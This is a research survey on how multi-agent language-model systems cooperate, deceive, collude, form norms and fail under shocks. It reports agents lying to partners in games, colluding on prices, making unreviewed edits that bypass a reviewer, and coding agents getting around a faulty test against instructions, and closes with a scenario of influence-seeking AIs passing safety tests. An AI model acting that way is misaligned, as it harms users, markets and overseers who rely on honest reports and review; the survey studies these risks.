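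Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied what happens when agents make mistakes. Their agents, all running the small model Gemma-3-12B, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The agents believed that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, which is above the 50% needed to make cooperation worthwhile. The software reversed an agent's choice 10% of the time, and the partner couldn't tell whether a move was accidental or deliberate.

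The researchers instructed some agents to be benevolent and others to be deceptive, and left the rest neutral. They ran 15 games for each pairing, with and without messages. After both players had defected, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them, because agents could explain what had happened and what they would do next. Neutral agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, and benevolent agents broke none. Deceptive agents broke 84%, but their partners could respond by refusing to cooperate, so deceptive agents didn't benefit from lying in the long run.

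It paid very well in a second game, where four agents shared an orchard. In each round, an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution that would eventually stop the apples growing. Cleaning earned nothing directly, and it benefited everyone, including agents that never did any. The following results are for one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones:

| Average points per round | Without messages | With messages |
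|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Messages made the group more productive, but the deceptive agent gained more than the group's total increase, so the others together ended up with less than they had without messages. Across the games with messages, deceptive agents claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more than they had without messages, and they couldn't stop a deceptive agent from sharing the benefits.

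Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's existing disposition. Because they instructed the deceptive agents to deceive, their study shows what such agents can do by communicating, but not how often agents would choose to deceive. The contrast between the games may be more useful. An AI can stop trading with a partner that cheats, but an agreement to slow AI development would resemble the orchard, since a developer that broke it would still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

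Communication can also increase cooperation while lowering average payoffs. In a four-player public goods game with punishment, Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128. Agents that announced their willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, so if the pool was shared equally, each token returned 0.4 tokens to its contributor. When the researchers raised the multiplier to 4, contributors got the whole token back and no longer had a reason to withhold it. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose too.

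### Lies without instructions

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would deceive each other without being told to. Four agents had about a minute to talk and choose among four rooms. Three rooms contained food. An agent alone in one of these rooms earned 2 points, two agents sharing one earned 1 point each, and a larger group earned nothing. The fourth was a "death room", where an agent lost a point. One agent knew which room this was, and the others didn't know that anyone had this information.

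Across eight models, the informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This broad measure includes staying silent as well as suggesting the death room to someone else. Agents were also told to maximise their scores, and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret, so many models may have treated deception as part of the game.

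Honest agents had trouble being believed. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% when it didn't. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that questioned it entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't question it.

When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the answer, without saying which, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Honest warnings also worked much better. The share of honest runs in which someone entered the death room dropped from 88% to 0.4%. The agents seem to have pressed the informed agent to come forward, which made silence harder. Some models lied more openly instead, and Grok 4.6 often denied knowing anything.

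### Pooling scattered facts

Honest agents with the same goal can still fail to tell each other what matters. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option. Each agent also had facts that nobody else knew, and these showed that the other option was better. A group succeeded if most of its members voted for the better option after a discussion.

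In 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models succeeded only 17 to 36% of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin once and all voted for the result. Yet a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that comparing groups with a fully informed agent separates failures of communication from failures of reasoning.

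Human groups make the same mistake. A meta-analysis described in *Consilience* (2026) found that people discussed facts they all knew far more than facts only one of them knew. More people can bring up a fact that everyone knows, and each repetition makes it seem more important.

An agent could avoid this mistake by giving more weight to what a lone agent reports, but that would make it easier to fool. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could catch it by noticing that its reports contradicted the others. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed close to 85% at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

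Mythos 5's results in both tests suggest that models can get better at sharing information without becoming more gullible. People also rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe. Most AI agents start each task with no reputation to lose, though agents that talk repeatedly can develop their own conventions, as the next section describes.

### Cooperation that nobody asked for

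People may also want to prevent agents from cooperating, and cutting off their communication seems an obvious way to do it. Price-fixing shows why this may fail. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same high price and share the profit equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly can take almost the whole profit once, but then faces a price war in which nobody earns anything. By the formula for repeated games, keeping the price high pays if the chance of another round is at least

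1 − 1/*n*.

This is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight. The calculation holds even if the sellers never talk, as long as they can see each other's prices.

Anthropic ran a game of this type with three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

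Agents that can talk to each other don't always collude. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three sellers set prices for ten rounds while exchanging open messages. The product cost 10 to supply, and the researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents were also given a patient personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance.

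Unwanted cooperation can also come from helpfulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in a shared code project. An agent that needed a change to the other's files had to ask a reviewer, who would reject changes that could harm an absent team. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. The agents shared no reward, but the owner of a file could still make the change for the other agent without a review.

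Normally, both agents could read everything in a shared channel, including requests addressed to the reviewer. In a test with GPT-6 Luna, owners made unreviewed changes for their peers in 86% of tasks with the shared channel and 20% without it. Without the channel, owners could no longer see requests meant for the reviewer and volunteer to help, but they still helped when a peer asked them directly. Some of these favours still harmed the absent team.

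Restricting agents' actions can work better than restricting their communication. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, owners still made unreviewed changes in 61% of tasks because they could see the requests. Telling owners to edit only what their own tasks required reduced this to zero, and they still completed those tasks.

### Agents that reply at different speeds

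In most of these experiments, the game waits for every agent to finish thinking. Real markets don't wait. The game run by Casey and colleagues didn't either, so slower models got fewer turns and sent fewer messages. During a takeoff, AIs of different generations may think and reply at very different speeds, and the more capable one won't always be faster. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) lists decision times in simple video games from about one second for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 166 seconds for DeepSeek Reasoner, a reasoning model.

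A speed gap can weaken the threat of retaliation. Suppose a fast agent can defect *k* times before a slower partner reacts and stops cooperating for good. If *d* is the chance of another round, then with Axelrod's payoffs the fast agent does at least as well by cooperating only when

*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.5.

If the slow agent reacts after one defection, a 50% chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. The chance must be at least 93% if the fast agent can defect ten times before the slow agent reacts, and 99.3% if it can defect a hundred times. The slow agent could protect itself with a simple program that stops cooperating as soon as it detects a defection, provided the defection is easy to recognise.

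*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) reports the closest experiment on this question. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice every second, but each change took effect only after a delay. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with delays of up to 20 seconds, running ten trials for each delay. They told the agents to maximise their own rewards and didn't suggest exploiting the delay.

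Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell substantially with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds. The drop makes sense because exploiting a cooperating partner earns 5 points a second instead of 3, so a 5-second delay lets an agent gain about 10 extra points before retaliation takes effect. In one trial, an agent took its partner's slow response as a sign of patience and decided to defect.

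A 20-second delay makes defection even more tempting, so incentives alone can't explain the recovery in cooperation. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that the agents had less time to get caught in cycles of exploitation and retaliation. The researchers had instructed the agents to be very agreeable, and the agents often resumed cooperating soon after a defection. A one-minute game with a long delay has time for only a few such cycles, so the recovery might disappear in a longer game.

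This study provides only suggestive evidence about takeoff. Both agents always had the same delay, so it shows agents exploiting slow responses but doesn't test a fast agent against a slow one. It also used only two models, both now well behind the best models, and a single personality.

Casey and colleagues also ran a separate version of their game in which the informed agent was slower than its partners. When they used their strongest method for making it more honest, the share of runs in which it got a food room to itself fell from 80% to 27%. One likely reason is that its partners could act on a warning before it had secured a room. An agent may therefore lose out by being honest with a faster partner, but the partners were also more trusting than those in the main experiment, so speed may not explain the whole drop.

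If these effects hold for more advanced AIs, a fast takeoff could make cooperation harder by putting AIs of very different speeds in contact before anyone had adapted the rules. Nishimoto and colleagues propose that the operators of shared systems even out delays, for example by moving servers so that every agent has an equally fast connection. Equally fast connections wouldn't help if one AI thought faster than the others. An operator would then have to make the faster AI wait, which would give its owner a reason to take it elsewhere. People would be slower than any of these agents, so they would need automatic safeguards that could act before a person had read the first message.

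## How shared norms form among AI agents and how long they last

AI agents that interact repeatedly can come to share rules that nobody wrote for them. Some are conventions, for which any choice will do as long as everyone makes the same one. A rule to drive on the left needs little enforcement, because no driver gains by breaking it. Other norms, such as a limit on fishing, require people to give something up, so these norms last only if people expect to lose more than they gain by breaking them. A new agent therefore has its own reasons to learn a convention, but may need pressure to follow a norm that requires a sacrifice.

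### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which players try to pick the same name as their partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with groups of 24 copies of a language model. For each game, software picks two agents at random and shows each a list of ten letters in random order. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games. Agents are told to maximise their own points, and they don't know that they belong to a group.

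Most games fail at first, because two agents choosing at random from ten letters match only a tenth of the time. But agents learn from each result. In a version with two letters, agents running Llama-3.1-70B repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that happens to get ahead therefore enters more agents' memories, produces more matches and spreads further. With three of the four models tested, the whole group shared one letter by about round 15, while the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

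Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good and even when individual agents had no preference. With only Q and M available, Llama-3.1-70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. This asymmetry gives M more successes, which makes the group more likely to settle on it. A developer who tested each agent before it had played would find no bias.

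In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that something similar can happen with prices and standard contract terms. A person can authorise an agent to make a bargain, but nobody authorises the terms that become the norm across thousands of bargains, even though those terms limit what each person's agent can get.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They filled the agents' memories with games in which everyone had played one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other. A large enough committed minority converted the whole group. In controlled experiments with people, the tipping point is about 25%. Among these models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. Groups running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the letter they were less inclined towards even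 without committed agents.

Critics objected that the models might be reproducing material from their training data, and that the way the game updates each agent's memory made the agreement trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the critics overlook the group biases and the tipping points. The point about the biases is persuasive. A model's training data may well have included the fact that players of the naming game end up agreeing, but that wouldn't explain why the model comes to favor M over Q only after a few games.

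### Agreement without a reward

The naming game rewards agents for matching. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment that removed this reward. Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and his colleagues gave each agent one of two meaningless options. They then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instructions to follow the majority. Even so, most of the ten models tested, from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, tended to adopt the more popular option.

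De Marzo and colleagues found that every model followed the same mathematical law, which physicists also use to describe how atoms in a magnet line up. Only one number differed between models, and the researchers call it the "majority force". In the simplest version of the magnet model, an agent chooses option A with probability

½(1 + tanh(*βm*)),

where *β* is the majority force, *m* is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If 60% of a group has chosen A, *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 3, the next agent chooses A 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With a force of 0.5, it chooses A only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. The dividing line is a force of 1.

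The researchers used the law to estimate how large a group could get before agreement became extremely unlikely. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally maintained agreement in larger groups, which supports the view that coordination improves with capability.

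Following a majority is useful only if the majority is right. De Marzo warns that individually aligned agents can settle into "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The agents also gave up nothing by agreeing, so the experiment offers little evidence about norms that require sacrifice.

### Norms that cost something

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reviews several experiments on costly norms. In an early one, Vallinder and Hughes had groups of twelve agents play a donor game, in which a gift is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. The incentives resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma.

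Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy and followed it for twelve rounds. The better-performing half then survived, and new agents replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but declined among GPT-4o agents, and groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

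These differences were between particular models released in 2024, so they aren't a ranking of the companies' current systems. Results also varied between groups running the same model, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to small differences at the start. The first generation may teach later ones to be generous or selfish.

Punishing a cheat can leave the punisher worse off. Suppose cheating earns an agent 3 points, a punished cheat loses 9, and the punisher loses 2. Cheating loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above one third. But each agent would rather leave the punishing to others, since the punisher alone loses points while the entire group benefits. A metanorm addresses this by having agents punish those who fail to punish cheats. If an agent that ignores cheating also risks losing 9 points, it does better by punishing cheats as long as that risk is above about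 22%. Punishing these bystanders also falls to individual agents, so a metanorm works best when agents are as willing to punish bystanders as they are to punish cheats.

Language models can develop metanorms. Anagnou and Salge describe experiments by Horiguchi and others in which agents came to punish those who failed to punish defectors. But when the researchers instructed the agents to be very bold and vengeful, nearly every agent cheated in two of ten runs, and the group punished anyone who tried to stop it. The researchers concluded that the other agents saw punishing a cheat as disrupting order.

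Punishment can uphold almost any norm, including one that harms outsiders. Anagnou and Salge give the example of simulated pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms settled on and enforced different prices, which were determined by the history of each run.

### What the experiments build in

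Anagnou and Salge argue that most of these experiments can't show which norms AI agents would form on their own. They propose three tests for a norm. Behaviour must become more uniform across the group. The uniformity must depend, now or in the past, on agents rewarding or punishing each other. And similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviour. Animals that all drink at the only water source for miles fail the second test, because they have nowhere else to drink. Trading firms that all race to be the fastest fail the third, because competition drives every such market to the same result.

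The second test requires agents to have a stake, meaning something they act as if they care about. In the naming game and the donor game, researchers gave them one by telling them to maximise their points or units. Theorists already knew that payoffs like these tend to produce conventions and cooperation. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake, but not which stakes and norms they would bring to a real economy. An agent buying supplies for a company might have instructions to "get a good deal" and a trained habit of being helpful to whoever it talks to, but no score to determine how it should weigh the two.

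De Marzo's experiment avoids this criticism because it offered no payoff. But its agents couldn't reward or punish each other, so their agreement would probably fail the second test. They may just have been following the majority, a habit learned from human writing.

The naming game passes all three tests in small groups but can fail the third in large ones. In a follow-up by Flint and others, a group's preference for one word grew stronger as the group got larger. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The researchers studied the largest groups using simulated agents that copied each model's measured tendencies. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer that runs millions of copies of one model may unintentionally settle many of their conventions in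 training.

Some research hints at the tendencies models bring to a group. In a study by Bito and others, models voted on questions with no correct answer after hearing colleagues argue for one side. Five of the six models conformed more when they had a social reason to, such as having their name on the ballot or having to keep working with the same colleagues. They acted as if others' reactions mattered to them, which would let a group enforce norms. Laurito and others found that when choosing between products, papers and films, models preferred descriptions written by language models more often than human judges did. If agents came to expect machine-written proposals from each other, people who wrote their own could be at a disadvantage even if no agent intended to exclude them.

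### Rules designed by people

People don't have to wait for good norms to emerge. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) examines five ways that agents with a shared goal can get bad results even when each acts sensibly. Agents may use up a shared resource (the tragedy of the commons), accumulate too many rules, fail to fit their work together, copy each other's mistakes (an information cascade), or leave the work to others (free riding). Anthropic had seen four of the five in its own agent teams, which range from a few agents to thousands.

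The researchers recreated the failures in controlled experiments and tested rules, procedures and incentives that political economists had studied in human societies. They are optimistic that such institutions can fix some of the problems, "at least in the short run". The fixes may not last, because rules that work for today's agents may not work for later ones.

Other experiments show that the right remedy depends on the task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose agents had to share things such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings tested, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget, whereas Anthropic's game-building swarms gained little from having a chief executive. For food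 orders, it worked well to block agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than just running them again.

Agents are also more likely to break a rule when they see colleagues get away with breaking it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who gave coding agents a faulty automated test, told them not to get around it, and let them report the fault instead. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that the system had accepted a colleague's shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In another, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rule.

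Vaid also planted a violation in networks of 256 agents. Over successive rounds, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30%, but warnings from agents that followed the rule limited its spread. Claude Opus 5.5 was much less susceptible than other models and identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted shortcut. Most of these experiments began with a deliberate violation, so they measure how misconduct spreads rather than how often it starts.

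When agents come from different companies, no single developer can set rules for all of them. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. Norms that require agents to make sacrifices would then be weakest where agents' interests conflict most, unless common law and property rights settled those disputes.

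### Can a norm outlast the agents that formed it?

Conventions can form quickly enough to emerge even during a very fast takeoff. If an agent needs 30 games to learn a convention and each game takes ten seconds, the whole group can agree in about five minutes. Norms that require agents to give something up probably take longer, because agents have to notice violations, punish them and find out whether others will do the same. But ten generations of the donor game are only 120 rounds, which software could finish in hours.

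The greater difficulty is that the group keeps changing. During a takeoff, developers would repeatedly replace their models, and each new model might arrive without the norms its predecessors formed. Suppose a demanding norm takes ten days to establish and each generation has to start afresh. If a new generation arrives every 300 days, the agents spend about 3% of their time without a settled norm. If one arrives every 30 days, that rises to a third, and if one arrives every ten days, the norm never settles. A faster takeoff does less damage if agents also learn norms faster, or if new models can inherit them.

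Vallinder and Hughes's donor game comes closest to testing whether norms pass from one generation of agents to the next. Half the agents left after each generation, and their replacements had only the survivors' advice and scores to learn from. Cooperation increased over the generations among Claude agents but declined among GPT-4o agents. The newcomers always ran the same model as the agents they replaced, so the experiment doesn't test whether a norm can survive the arrival of a more capable model with different training.

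The naming game involved no turnover, but when Ashery and colleagues filled Llama-3.1-70B agents' memories with a convention that ran against the model's tendencies, the group soon dropped it. A new model given its predecessor's records might drop such conventions too. The 1,000-agent experiment is less informative here, because its agents had no memory and no new ones joined. Vaid's coding agents learned to cheat from their colleagues' records, so written records can evidently pass on bad conduct as well as good.

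Whether newcomers arrive gradually or all at once could matter as much as how often they arrive. If 2% of the agents in a market are new each day, the established majority can teach them. But if one company's model runs 40% of the agents and the company upgrades them all overnight, the newcomers would exceed the 25% tipping point found in people and could overturn conventions that had lasted for years. They might still adapt, because the committed agents in the naming game were programmed never to change their choice, while upgraded agents trading with the other 60% would have good reason to learn their conventions.

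That reason is much weaker for a norm that requires sacrifice, especially if the newcomer is stronger than the agents enforcing it. In the earlier example, cheating gained 3 points and punishment took away 9, so a one-in-three chance of punishment was enough to deter cheating. If a more capable newcomer can limit its loss to 4 points, the chance has to be at least 75%. The newcomer may also be better at hiding what it does. In a slow takeoff, each generation would be only slightly stronger than the last, so older agents could still punish newcomers while the newcomers learned the norm. In a fast takeoff, the newcomers might already be too strong for older agents to enforce the norm.

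Developers could try to train norms into each new model so that it didn't have to learn them from other agents. But the results may not carry over from one model to the next, as when Claude Fable 5 treated its rivals worse than Opus 4.8 had. Replacing models could also help people by breaking up harmful norms, such as an agreement to keep prices high. The benefit might be brief, though, since the new models could form a cartel as quickly as Anthropic's pricing agents did.

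## What shocks do to groups of similar agents

A shock, such as an overnight change of models, can break up successful cooperation. It can also make many agents do the same harmful thing at once, which is most likely when the agents are alike. Hubinger expected similar AIs to cooperate easily, but similarity can also make a group fragile.

### How one mistake can end cooperation

In 1980, Axelrod ran a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its partner's previous move. Two agents using tit for tat keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake. But suppose a fault makes agent A defect in round 2 when it meant to cooperate. The table shows what follows, with C for cooperating, D for defecting and A's move first. The bottom row shows a different rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", under which an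 agent repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two copycats** | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| **Two win-stay, lose-shift agents** | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They take turns punishing each other until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is equally likely to leave both cooperating or both defecting, and the mistake after that starts the retaliation again. Over a long game, each copycat cooperates only half the time and averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose by coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this holds for any error rate between zero and a half. When mistakes are rarer, retaliation starts less often but lasts longer, because only another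 mistake can end it.

Copycats can end a cycle of retaliation by occasionally forgiving a defection. If each forgives a third of the time, a slip leads to two further defections on average, and the cycle has only a 13% chance of lasting more than five rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs, a third is also about as often as an agent can safely forgive. A partner that deliberately defects once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the agent punishes it. With a two-thirds chance of punishment, the expected loss is also 2 points, so the partner gains nothing on average. If the agent forgave more often, the partner would gain by defecting.

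An agent that knows it has defected by mistake can also accept its punishment without retaliating. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that such contrition restores cooperation even faster than generosity when the other players have already adapted to mistakes, but that generosity works better when they haven't.

The best way to recover from a mistake depends on whether agents take turns. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that win-stay, lose-shift agents recover quickly when they move at the same time, but get stuck in a cycle of defections when they take turns. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared 26 simple strategies in a turn-taking game. Each favour took 1 point from the giver and gave the partner 3, and 5% of moves went wrong. Copycats and win-stay, lose-shift agents recovered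 better when paired with each other than with their own kind. Over 100 moves each, two copycats earned 104.5 points apiece and two win-stay, lose-shift agents earned 106.5, while a copycat and a win-stay, lose-shift agent playing each other earned 176.7 and 162.3.

Similar agents can do just as well if their shared rule is forgiving. A strategy that Zagorsky and colleagues call Forgiver punishes a defection once and then offers to cooperate again, whatever its partner does. Two Forgivers recover from a slip within three rounds, and earned 174.8 points each. But against an agent that always defected, Forgiver lost 36.1 points while the defector gained 148.4.

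A crisis can make forgiveness too expensive. If *ε* is the chance that a move goes wrong, a long-running population of Forgivers can keep out constant defectors when a favour is worth more than

(2 + *ε* − *ε*²)/(1 − 2*ε*)

times what it costs. At an error rate of 5%, the favour has to be worth about 2.3 times its cost. At 20%, it has to be worth 3.6 times its cost. Agents whose favours are worth three times what they cost could therefore cooperate in normal times but lose that protection during an outage that garbled a fifth of their moves, even if nobody's goals had changed.

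Language models can get stuck in the same way. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe a game in which two agents that could not communicate cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Their retaliation fell out of step, as in the table. By round 20, each had decided the other was "unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected until the game ended in round 30.

A long run of mutual defection may also make agents worse at recognising a partner that would cooperate. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), a small reasoning model played against scripted opponents and could see only the last ten rounds. As more of those rounds were mutual defections, the model increasingly mistook a copycat for an agent that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where it misjudged a copycat, it had identified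 the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then switched. The mistake was partly understandable, since ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent, but the model could have told them apart by offering to cooperate once.

### How well groups recover from disruption

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) proposes a way to measure recovery in larger groups. Researchers run a group with and without a disruption, then compare the two runs to see how far performance falls and how much the group recovers.

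*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method to compare people with agents running GPT-4. Each group picked apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more remained on a tree, and a tree vanished permanently once someone took its last apple. A greedy bot harvested throughout. One to three times per game, the researchers also removed apples at random. Each apple on a tree with more than one had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed.

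People recovered well even from the harshest disruptions, and talking to each other helped them only a little. The GPT-4 agents did much worse as the disruptions grew, especially when they couldn't exchange messages. When they could, they coped with moderate disruptions but still did badly when losses were both frequent and severe. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, whereas the agents usually took it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap between people and agents may have narrowed.

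Some newer models also adapt poorly. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute towards preventing a shared loss. Even when the instructions said that only an agent's own payoff mattered, just one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. When scripted partners made every contribution a waste, no model stopped contributing altogether. This rigidity can be hard to see in a group of copies, because agents following a fixed habit may behave just like agents responding to the stakes. People might discover the difference only when a shock changed the stakes.

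Training can make a group recover better from shocks. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) studied simple agents that learned a similar apple game by trial and error. They ranked 500 runs by how well the group recovered from losing apples, and used the ranking to derive a reward for behaviour that helps recovery. They then trained agents on a mix of this reward and the apples each agent ate.

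The trained agents faced a loss of apples, a period of slow regrowth and a spell in which one agent moved at random. They ate the last apple in 13.2% of runs. In a larger world with four agents and one disruption, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 runs, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for eating. The trained agents also ate more, because the apples lasted longer. But these agents could see their whole world, and the researchers had chosen by hand which features the reward could depend on, whereas few people would know in advance what to reward in a real economy.

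### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. Anthropic saw this repeatedly in its experiments. In an early version of its game-building task, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a swarm instructed to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

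Agents that choose the same branch name do little harm, but the same habit can be damaging when agents compete or share resources. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected in the same round, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

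Similarity can make a group much more fragile without making any agent less reliable. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in an unfamiliar situation, and the system they run collapses if more than half of them fail. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents fail each time and a collapse is practically impossible. If they are copies that always make the same choice, they all fail together 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one collapse over a hundred unfamiliar situations is about 63%.

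If three unrelated models each run a third of the agents, a collapse requires two of the models to fail in the same situation, and its chance over a hundred situations drops to about 3%. Using even a few different models could therefore make a system much safer, if they don't share the same weaknesses. But models trained on much of the same text, or on data from each other, might well share some.

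Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) supports this, finding that model families differed markedly in how much they cooperated in the same game. Even related versions of one model could produce different group behaviour. Results from thirty copies with the same instructions and starting time therefore probably exaggerate how alike the agents in a real market would be.

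A crisis can remove some of the differences between similar agents. Agents that normally do different jobs for different companies might all receive the same error message when a payment network fails. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. The differences between agents may therefore protect least during a crisis, when protection is most needed.

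An outside disturbance doesn't necessarily make a group of agents more varied. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers periodically added unrelated text to the instructions of models whose conversation had become repetitive. The topics shifted briefly, then returned to a narrow range for the rest of the 200 rounds. The researchers tried this in only three runs. They also didn't add the text to the agents' memories, so a more lasting disturbance might have had a larger effect.

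### A chain of failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how dependence on AI could turn an ordinary crisis into a permanent loss of control. In Christiano's account, training tries out huge numbers of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would have a reason to score well, since people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Tests for good behaviour might not remove such AIs, because passing the tests would also help them gain influence.

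At first, these AIs would mostly be useful. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would understand the danger in general terms, but they would struggle to measure it and might not want to pay for protection. If they dealt quickly with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that changed their minds.

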